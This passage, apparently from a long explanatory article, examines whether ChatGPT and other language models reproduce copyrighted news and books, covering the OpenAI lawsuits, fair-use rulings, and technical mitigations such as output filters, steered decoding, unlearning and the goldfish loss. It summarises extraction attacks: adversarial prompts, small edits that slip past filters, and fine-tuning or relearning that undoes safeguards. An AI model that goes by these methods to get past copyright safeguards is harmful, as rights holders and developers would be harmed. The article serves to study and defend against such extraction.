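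The rate OpenAI's expert found for news is very low, but it would still produce about 1,200 cases in a billion chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, more than a billion people use its models each week, so a billion chats is not a large number for the company. This projection is rough. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, a count of 24 would be consistent with about 800 to 1,800 cases per billion. The lawsuit also covers only older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and current ones may copy more often or less often.

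### What the experts got by trying

OpenAI's expert also sent prompts about 710 of the publishers' articles, chosen at random. None of the more than 68,000 answers contained regurgitated text. This is good evidence that ordinary questions about a typical article don't lead the model to reproduce its wording.

The absence of failures among 710 articles is weaker evidence about the whole archive, because about 100 answers on the same article are not 100 independent tests. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 0.4% of all the articles could still be open to copying by such prompts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works in dispute at 10.8 million, and 0.4% of that is more than 40,000.

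In another study, the same expert used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, which are designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The expert tried to extract 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of the text.

According to OpenAI, experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis sent over 250 million prompts, using models that the public can't access and settings available only through the API. They recovered some text from fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

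For a 1,000-word article, 4.4% is 44 words, which is too short to replace the original. But 4.4% is an average, and the models may have reproduced a few articles at length, like the examples in the *Times*'s original complaint. The number of articles affected could also be large. If the 2.6% limit applied to all 10.8 million works, the experts could recover something from as many as 280,000 of them.

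The evidence on books also looks different depending on whether one considers the rate or the number of successful attempts. The authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which supplied a passage from a book for the model to continue. OpenAI emphasizes that only 0.53% of the attempts worked, and that the longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. Only three excerpts were longer than 300 words, all from one of George R. R. Martin's books. But that rate still amounts to about 28,000 successful attempts. The results support OpenAI's claim that this is an impractical way to read a novel, but they also show that the models had memorized some of the text.

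### Why the book studies can also be right

Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of several novels from a commercial chatbot, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found copied runs of hundreds of words after fine-tuning. These results are consistent with a rate of 0.00012% because the book studies measured how much of a particular book a determined person could recover. The rate comes from experts who searched chats for any copied passage across all uses of ChatGPT, including recipes, homework and computer code.

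The texts and models also differed. Ahmed and colleagues mostly tested famous novels, and their highest scores came from Anthropic's Claude rather than an OpenAI model. The publishers' works are mainly old news articles. According to OpenAI, the *Times* published over 95% of its works in the case before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds of them before 1981. Few websites are likely to have copied an ordinary news report from the 1970s, so a model has had little chance to memorize it.

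The rate in the chats is the product of two others:

copies / all chats = (relevant chats / all chats) × (copies / relevant chats)

Here, a relevant chat is one related to a publisher's article. Most chats aren't, so the overall rate of copying would be tiny even if ChatGPT often copied articles in relevant chats.

An estimate from an earlier dispute gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. OpenAI (2025) told the court in a November letter that the publishers and their expert had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled chats to contain relevant output, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The expert made this estimate before OpenAI produced the chats. If it was right and all 24 cases were among the relevant chats, the copying rate among relevant chats would be between 2% and 12%, at least 16,000 times the headline rate. These percentages are only an illustration, because the estimate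 may have been wrong and "relevant" can mean many things.

The 24 cases also reveal little about refusal training itself. In the brief on books, OpenAI credits four safeguards: removing duplicates from the training data, adjusting pretraining to discourage memorization, training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering their output. The chats show the combined effect of all four and of most users' lack of interest in old articles. A chat about a recipe and a chat in which ChatGPT refused to recite an article both count as chats without copying. To measure the refusals, the experts would have to find the chats in which someone asked for protected text and count how many ended in a refusal, a copy or a summary.

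The 0.00012% rate covers only text that ChatGPT copied from a few publishers, not from all sources. When Aerni and colleagues gave 2024 models ordinary writing tasks, about one answer in 10,000 contained at least 1,000 characters of text from the web. That is roughly 80 times the rate in the chats, even though the copied passages had to be much longer. They could find more copying because they searched for text from across the web.

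### The fight over the sample

In July 2026, the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose. They also asked it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. Under their request, the publishers could still use the sample to show how ChatGPT handles their articles.

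The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued and kept deleting them after a court ordered it on May 13, 2025, to stop. The deleted chats included more than a million already selected for the sample, which OpenAI replaced with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say 10% of the sample was replaced, although the figures they itemize come to about 9%. They argue that the resulting sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched pages from the web.

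The replacements alone are unlikely to have hidden widespread copying. Even if OpenAI replaced 2 million chats, and those chats contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have had about 46 cases instead of 24, or fewer than one per 400,000 chats. The effect of the other deletions is harder to estimate, because people who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them.

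The publishers also object to redactions. The first version of the sample, from December 2025, had 19 billion redactions, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called it "unusable." OpenAI supplied a version with fewer a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the News Plaintiffs say the remaining redactions still hampered their searches. The redactions could matter more than the replacements. News articles contain many names, and if OpenAI's software had masked a name in the middle of a copied paragraph, a search for exact matches would have found two short pieces or nothing. That might partly explain why the longest matches were so short, but it depends on how many such redactions were left.

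The most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court. The company had said it had no practical way to search its logs for the publishers' text. According to the publishers, an OpenAI witness later testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which had tools for testing regurgitation and, by June 2023, a set of 78 million de-identified chats.

OpenAI rejects these accusations. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company responded on August 14 that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were objecting to routine practices in a heavily litigated case. The headline of MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* puts its position more bluntly. OpenAI had earlier objected on privacy grounds to handing over the chats. Wang rejected that argument, and Bloomberg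 Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) covers the later refusal to reconsider. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

No ruling on the sanctions request appears to have been published. Stein has also not decided the requests for summary judgment, in which each side argues that the important facts are undisputed and that it should win without a trial. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), written in late November, all the briefs in the authors' case had been filed, but no hearing date had been set. OpenAI overstates its position when it describes its evidence on regurgitation as undisputed, because the publishers are asking the court to throw out the sample behind that evidence.

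### How safeguards count toward fair use

American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the market for the work. A safeguard can affect how much of the copied material the public sees, and therefore how a court weighs the purpose, the amount and the market effect, although it can't change what the developer copied for training.

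The main precedent on safeguards is the *Google Books* case. Google scanned millions of books and let people search them, showing a few three-line snippets of each. In 2015, a federal appeals court found this to be fair use, even though someone who combined snippets could reveal up to 16% of a book. Google's restrictions kept the snippets from substituting for the book. OpenAI argues that its position is stronger, because it doesn't intend ChatGPT to show any copied text and the experts recovered a smaller share of the works.

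Google, however, could set an exact limit because its software chose which lines to show. A language model refuses with some probability that varies with the request, so OpenAI needs evidence, such as the chats, to show that its limit holds.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on training with copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies. Alsup accepted, for the purposes of the ruling, the plaintiffs' claim that the model had kept compressed copies of their books. But the plaintiffs didn't allege that any infringing copy had reached a user, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup noted that the case would have been different if the outputs had been infringing.

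Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer. As OpenAI recounts the decision, Meta had added safeguards, and the authors' experts could get no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Meta's Llama models to read those books in any meaningful way. The ruling was narrow and rested largely on the authors' failure to offer good evidence of market harm.

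The choice of books probably made a big difference. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, from Llama 3.1 70B. A lawsuit over *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would have had very different evidence, even with the same model and safeguards.

The US Copyright Office took a similar approach in a report on AI training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It said the amount a developer copies may count less heavily against fair use if effective limits keep the model from outputting protected text. Courts don't have to follow the Office, and its reasoning applies only if the limits are effective. A refusal that stops plain requests may fail against altered ones.

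Both California rulings concern training. OpenAI acknowledges in both its briefs that a claim about a particular output would need a separate analysis. A court could therefore find that training ChatGPT was fair use and still hold that one long copied passage infringed copyright.

The publishers' case for infringement in training doesn't depend on how often ChatGPT recites their articles. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argued in their October brief that OpenAI copied whole articles for the same purpose the articles already served, delivering news to readers, and that OpenAI must prove its copying did not harm their market. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 cases and argued that training was transformative,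 meaning that it used the articles for a new purpose.

### When the model itself may be a copy

A German court gave memorization much more weight. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely word for word in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright through these outputs and by memorizing the lyrics in its models. It found that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't cover such copies. Because the requests were so simple, the court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI could appeal.

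The outputs are somewhat surprising because GPT-4o refused every plain request for lyrics in *SHIELD*. Refusals may have been less reliable for German songs or in other versions of the product.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, better refusals could have prevented OpenAI's infringing outputs, but the memorized lyrics in the weights would still have infringed. In *Bartz*, by contrast, Alsup could assume that the model contained copies and still rule for Anthropic. Better refusals might also have helped OpenAI by making the memorization harder to prove, since GEMA used ChatGPT's recitation of the lyrics to show that the models contained them.

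American law leaves more room for argument about whether a model is a copy. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. The Copyright Office thinks the answer depends on whether the model's weights have retained a substantial amount of protected expression. Cooper and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that the answer may depend on how easily people can extract the work from the model.

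On that view, the same model could be a copy of one book and not of another. The case for calling Llama 3.1 70B a copy would be strong for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which it reproduced almost in full, and much weaker for *The Da Vinci Code*, most of which is impractical to extract.

A court using this test would also have to decide whether to count the safeguards. They would presumably count for more with ChatGPT than with a downloadable model like Llama, whose users can remove them. If the court looked at the weights alone, safeguards outside the model would make no difference.

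### Whose use is realistic?

Sag, who is not a party to the case, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge whether training is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. Hendrix lists the brief among those supporting neither side, although Sag argues that the purpose of OpenAI's training strongly favors fair use.

Such a standard would favor OpenAI on most of the evidence here. Ordinary users don't send 5.3 million prompts to read part of a novel, and they never see the models and settings that the publishers' experts used. The chats would become some of the most important evidence in the case, so the dispute over missing and redacted chats would matter more.

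But realistic use includes more than the average chat. In the GEMA case, very ordinary requests produced the lyrics. Someone trying to get around a paywall is also a realistic user, and 20 million chats on mostly unrelated subjects don't measure how often that person succeeds. Few people would try to extract a whole novel, but Ahmed and colleagues found with Gemini 2.5 Pro that those who do can get most of one cheaply.

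## What works besides refusing?

Developers can also compare an answer with protected texts before the user sees it, steer the model away from copying while it writes, try to remove a text from a trained model, or keep the model from memorizing it during training. Each approach has reduced copying in tests. They differ in cost, in how they handle near copies, and in whether they still work once someone else controls the model.

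### Checking the finished text

An output filter needs a quick way to tell whether any part of an answer appears in a large collection of protected text. A common method cuts the collection into short overlapping sequences and stores them in an index. The invented sentence from the discussion of fine-tuning, "Marta locked the shop and walked back to the harbor in the rain," has 13 words and contains nine five-word sequences. The first two are "Marta locked the shop and" and "locked the shop and walked."

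If a model writes the same sentence with "port" instead of "harbor," the filter finds the first five sequences in its index but not the last four, which all include the changed word. Because the five sequences overlap, the filter joins them into one match of nine words. A filter that blocks matches of ten words or more would let the sentence through, although 12 of its 13 words are the same. A lower limit would catch it but also block more stock phrases.

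A Bloom filter keeps such an index small by recording sequences without storing their text. For each sequence, several formulas pick positions in a long row of zeros and change them to ones. To look up a sequence, the program checks the positions those formulas pick for it. If any is still zero, the sequence isn't in the index. If all are ones, it probably is, but other sequences may have set those positions. The filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes reports a false match. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues needed only 1.6 gigabytes to index the frequently repeated ten-token sequences in an 800-gigabyte training collection.

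Google uses an output filter in Gemini. When the filter stops a reply, the API gives the reason as "RECITATION." Google Cloud's reference page *vertexai.preview.generative_models.FinishReason* defines this as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations." *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports empty replies that named the book and marked where the match began and ended. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of these books to check against. A plain Bloom filter couldn't name the book, so the system must at least store more information than such a filter does.

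The filter doesn't catch everything. The fine-tuned Gemini reproduced a long passage of *Sapiens*, even though that book was among those that set off the filter, and Ahmed and colleagues got most of a Harry Potter novel past it. Google hasn't published what triggers the filter, so outsiders can't tell why it let these passages through. It can also block legitimate work. One developer complained that it cut off answers about legal documents they had uploaded.

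### Why near copies get through

In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested a very strict filter, called MemFree, on the now outdated GPT-Neo models. Whenever the next token would complete a ten-token sequence in the index, MemFree rejects it and takes the next most probable token, so no indexed sequence can appear in the output.

The models still produced text that a reader would recognize as copied. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or punctuation, or wrote "&" for "and," and then continued the passage. Blocking one token leaves the rest of the memorized text highly probable, so a model can often return to it after a small change. When near copies were counted along with exact ones, the unfiltered models appeared to have memorized up to twice as much text.

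GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked output that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues found that Copilot could still output well-known code with different capitalization, small errors or altered spacing. Requests for code in a slightly different style also got past the filter.

A filter can ignore differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, but it can't list every possible rewording. *SCOPE* (2025), a later study of copyright safeguards, describes the MemFree filter as vulnerable to paraphrases and minor edits.

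Another option is to rewrite a copied passage instead of blocking a single token. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds copied passages with a Bloom filter and uses a second model to reword them. It checks the new version and repeats the process if copied text remains. If several rounds fail to remove the copied text, the system can decline to answer.

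Researchers tested the rewriting method on a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had fine-tuned on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. Rewriting reduced the share of answers containing a copied passage of more than 100 characters from around 20% to 0.0%. The longest match with an article's real continuation fell from 542 characters to 54 with rewriting and 73 with MemFree, while a system prompt against copying left it at 542. With rewriting, the model answered questions about the articles almost as well as it had without protection.

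About 11% of the rewritten answers still contained a copied passage of more than 50 characters. Some of these matches were harmless. The name "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", for example, is 62 characters long. Declining to give the answers that contained a match brought the rate to zero, but the average relevance score fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee that no long exact copy of an indexed text gets through, but the guarantee doesn't cover paraphrases or texts missing from the index.

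### Steering the model while it writes

Software that acts during generation can use the model's token probabilities, which a filter on finished text never sees. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, adapted a method called R-CAD that steers a model away from known passages. It searches a blocklist for a passage related to the request, then runs the model once with that passage in the input and once without it. Having the passage in the input makes its words more likely, so the software can identify those words and penalize them:

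adjusted score = (1 + α) × score without the passage − α × score with it

The scores are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Running the model twice roughly halves its speed. The method also penalizes facts, not just wording. When the search always found the exact article, the model's score on questions about it fell from 40.5 to 5.7 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues found that R-CAD sometimes produced garbled text with missing spaces and nonexistent words.

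Other methods need no blocklist. TokenSwap, introduced in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), replaces a large model's probabilities for a set of common words with those from a small model, which has usually memorized less. This can be enough to break up a long memorized passage.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, their software blends its predictions with those of a more capable model that may have memorized protected works:

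blended probability ∝ (safe model's probability)ʷ × (capable model's probability)¹⁻ʷ

The software chooses the smallest weight w, between 0 and 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of the safe model, measured by KL divergence. Where the two models agree, the software uses the capable model without restriction, and the unused distance carries over to later tokens. If the prompt itself looks memorized, the software reduces the allowed distance from the start, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

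For example, suppose the capable model gives the next word of a memorized novel a probability of 0.99 and the safe model gives it 0.05. If all other words count as one alternative and w is 0.5, the blended probability is about 0.70. The copied word is still the most likely choice, but the chance of reproducing a passage of 50 such words falls from 61% to about one in 78 million.

He and colleagues tested the method on 16 copyrighted novels with six pairs of models. They measured how much of the "copying gap" it closed, the difference in copying between the unprotected capable model and the safe one. For Llama 3.1 70B paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion weights, the table shows the best quality each method reached while closing at least 75% of the gap.

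| Method | Factual accuracy (0 to 1) | Fluency (1 to 5) | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | – |

A system prompt against copying didn't reach 75% for any of the six pairs, but this wasn't a fair test of system prompts because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. The comparison also disadvantaged MemFree and R-CAD, whose blocklist for each request held only the one passage that a search had retrieved. The results for Anchored Decoding are still impressive, especially given its small effect on speed. But the 75% is an average over several measures of overlap and doesn't show how long the worst remaining copies were.

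### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Anchored Decoding also comes with a formal guarantee, based on an idea called near access-freeness. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) introduced it to reflect a rule of copyright law that copying requires access to the original. In its strictest form, the guarantee compares a model with a safe model that never had access to the work:

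chance of copying ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model produces the same text

If k is 20, the protected model can produce the text at most about a million times as often as the safe model. This limit is strong for a page of a novel, which the safe model would essentially never write by chance, but weak for a short or predictable sentence. The limit also fails if the safe model had access to the text, for instance because an openly licensed web page quoted the novel.

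The main version of Anchored Decoding limits the average divergence instead of the worst case. In their experiments, He and colleagues tried total budgets from 20 to 4,000 for a 200-token answer. The largest budgets are too loose to rule out copying, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still give a user an exact copy of a work. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, so a model could reveal a little of a work in each answer until the user has all of it. A single prompt can also be enough if it describes the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, precisely enough to identify the work. Cohen's proof uses models designed to fail in these ways, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

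Cohen proposes a stronger guarantee for users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it. Differential privacy, a way of training that strictly limits the influence of each example, can provide it if the developer first removes duplicates from the training data, including adaptations and other derived works. Cohen acknowledges that removing them all is unrealistic for the huge collections used in pretraining. Differential privacy also makes models worse, and in 2022 Ippolito and colleagues noted that no leading large language model used it.

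### Removing text from a finished model

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on a particular text. The simplest version reverses the training objective, lowering the text's probability instead of raising it. Other versions also train the model on text it should retain, to limit damage to the rest of what it has learned.

Wei and colleagues compared four versions of unlearning with the other safeguards on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model that they fine-tuned on news articles. They measured the output's similarity to the original text in eight ways. A method's win rate in the table is the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen passage and measure. The win rate ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much copying remains.

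| Method | Win rate | Facts from blocked articles | General knowledge | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning | 30.3–66.2% | 16.9–28.3 | 15.8–33.1 | 1.00 |

R-CAD's score for facts looks perfect only because the method was inactive during those questions. When it was active, the score was the 5.7 mentioned above. The system prompt did well on average, but the model still produced some long copies, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

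Three of the four unlearning versions had the highest win rates, but unlearning removed roughly 30% to 60% of the model's factual knowledge. The loss was about as large for news articles that nobody had asked to block. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a publisher's request to stop copying doesn't require removing facts such as who won an election, but removing the fact is the goal when the request concerns a leaked home address.

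Wei and colleagues also tested articles placed in the model's input, as happens when an assistant fetches a web page. Unlearning doesn't apply there, but system prompts and MemFree do. The better choice depended on the model. On news articles, the system prompt had a higher win rate than MemFree with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 (59.1% against 45.7%), but a lower one with the 70-billion-weight version (28.4% against 62.8%).

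### Does unlearned material come back?

A model that no longer outputs a text may have lost it or may still store it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two cases. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth.

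After models had unlearned facts from pretraining, retraining them on some of those facts brought their accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of its original level, for every unlearning method tested. Lucky guesses make up part of that figure because the questions were multiple choice. It is still strong evidence that most of the information had stayed in the weights, since retraining couldn't have restored the other facts if unlearning had removed them. The test used facts instead of long passages, but the result resembles how training on Murakami's novels brought back text from other authors' books.

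*Divergence Decoding* (2026) steers a model with auxiliary models and can then train the effect into its weights. The resulting model leaked no more under repeated sampling than one retrained without the data. This is encouraging, but the benchmark uses invented information that researchers add by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger also warn that tests can overestimate unlearning when the model was taught the facts this way.

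Most later tests have also found that retraining can reverse unlearning. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on questions about dangerous biology, and none of the methods tested prevented this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless training on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

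*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports a more promising result. After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a tenth of the material it was supposed to forget. Extracting the material from one version remained about as hard as extracting it from a model that had never trained on it. The researchers suggest that their method moves the model further from its original state, so reversing it may take more fine-tuning. A longer attack might therefore still succeed.

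Training a new model may be more reliable than repairing the old one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning could reverse unlearning, even in a model trained to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data. They then trained a second model, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. It learned the wanted behavior but not the unwanted abilities. Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also tried starting from a partly randomized copy of the old weights, which takes less.

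### Keeping text out of the weights

Removing duplicates from the training data is the most practical way to reduce memorization, because models mostly memorize text that appears many times. But a developer can't easily remove every quotation of a famous novel from reviews, essays and forum posts, and models sometimes memorize text that appears only once.

Leaving a work out of the training data gives better protection, if the developer can find all the copies. Even a licensed collection can contain unauthorized copies. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that licenses Reddit posts, some of which may infringe copyright.

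Omitting all protected works could also make the model much less capable. In the Anchored Decoding study, the two models trained only on open text scored 0.09 and 0.16 for factual accuracy, compared with about 0.5 when combined with a larger model. But this gap exaggerates the loss in accuracy from using only open text, because those two models had 1.8 and 7 billion weights, while two of the three larger models had at least 70 billion.

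A developer can also train on a text without teaching the model all of it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduces the "goldfish loss," which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still reads them as context for later tokens but never learns to predict them. Training skips the same tokens each time an identical passage appears, so the model doesn't learn them through repetition and has to guess every one to recite the passage.

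Suppose training skips one token in three and the model predicts each of the others with probability 0.999. The chance of reproducing a passage then depends on its length and on how easily the model can guess the skipped tokens.

| Length of passage | Ordinary training | Skipped tokens guessed 95% of the time | Skipped tokens guessed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 98.4% | 75.3% | 2.5% |
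| 50 tokens | 95% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 500 tokens | 61% | 0.014% | practically zero |

The first two figures for 16 tokens match the paper's example. Most of the benefit comes in long passages and text that is hard to guess.

The goldfish loss has also worked on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on public-domain books and tested whether the models could continue passages from those books for 500 tokens. After seeing a passage 128 times, the ordinary 8-billion-weight model usually scored above 0.95, where 1 is a complete match. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4, although their training skipped only 2% of tokens. They did about as well as the ordinary models on other tasks.

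In *Democratizing AI* (2025), the goldfish loss reduced exact copying by models with 70 and 405 billion weights to about the level seen with text they hadn't been trained on in the experiment. Copying by the largest model still rose slightly during training, probably because it had already memorized some of the skipped tokens in pretraining. The goldfish loss can't undo memorization that happened before it was used.

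Skipping some tokens during training protects short secrets less than longer text. If training skips 2% of tokens at random, a ten-token phone number has about an 82% chance of containing no skipped token. Near copies can also weaken the protection, because if two versions of a text differ just before a skipped token, training may skip that token in one version and teach it in the other.

### When someone else controls the model

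Customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's service never receive the weights, so the developer still runs the model and can filter its output, as Google does with Gemini. Anchored Decoding should also still apply, because it measures distance from the safe model, which the customer can't change. However, He and colleagues tested it only on base models.

| Safeguard | Customer fine-tunes on the developer's servers | Anyone can download the weights |
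|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Still works if the developer applies it | Users can leave it out |
| Steering during generation | Still works if the developer applies it | Users can leave it out |
| Unlearning | May come undone, but the developer can repeat it | May come undone |
| Limiting memorization in training | Lasts | Lasts |

Unlearning is more useful than the retraining tests suggest when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that a developer can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning. Adding it again lowered the model's scores on the dangerous questions, even when the customer had fine-tuned the model on the forbidden material itself. The researchers say this step takes little compute for a company that keeps control of the weights.

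*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* argues that better filters and stronger refusal training may not solve the problem as long as protected works remain in the training data and people can fine-tune the models. This seems too pessimistic for models on a developer's servers, since a good filter doesn't depend on what the weights contain. The argument is much more convincing for downloadable models, because their developers can't add a filter or repeat unlearning on copies that other people already have. They have to limit memorization before release.
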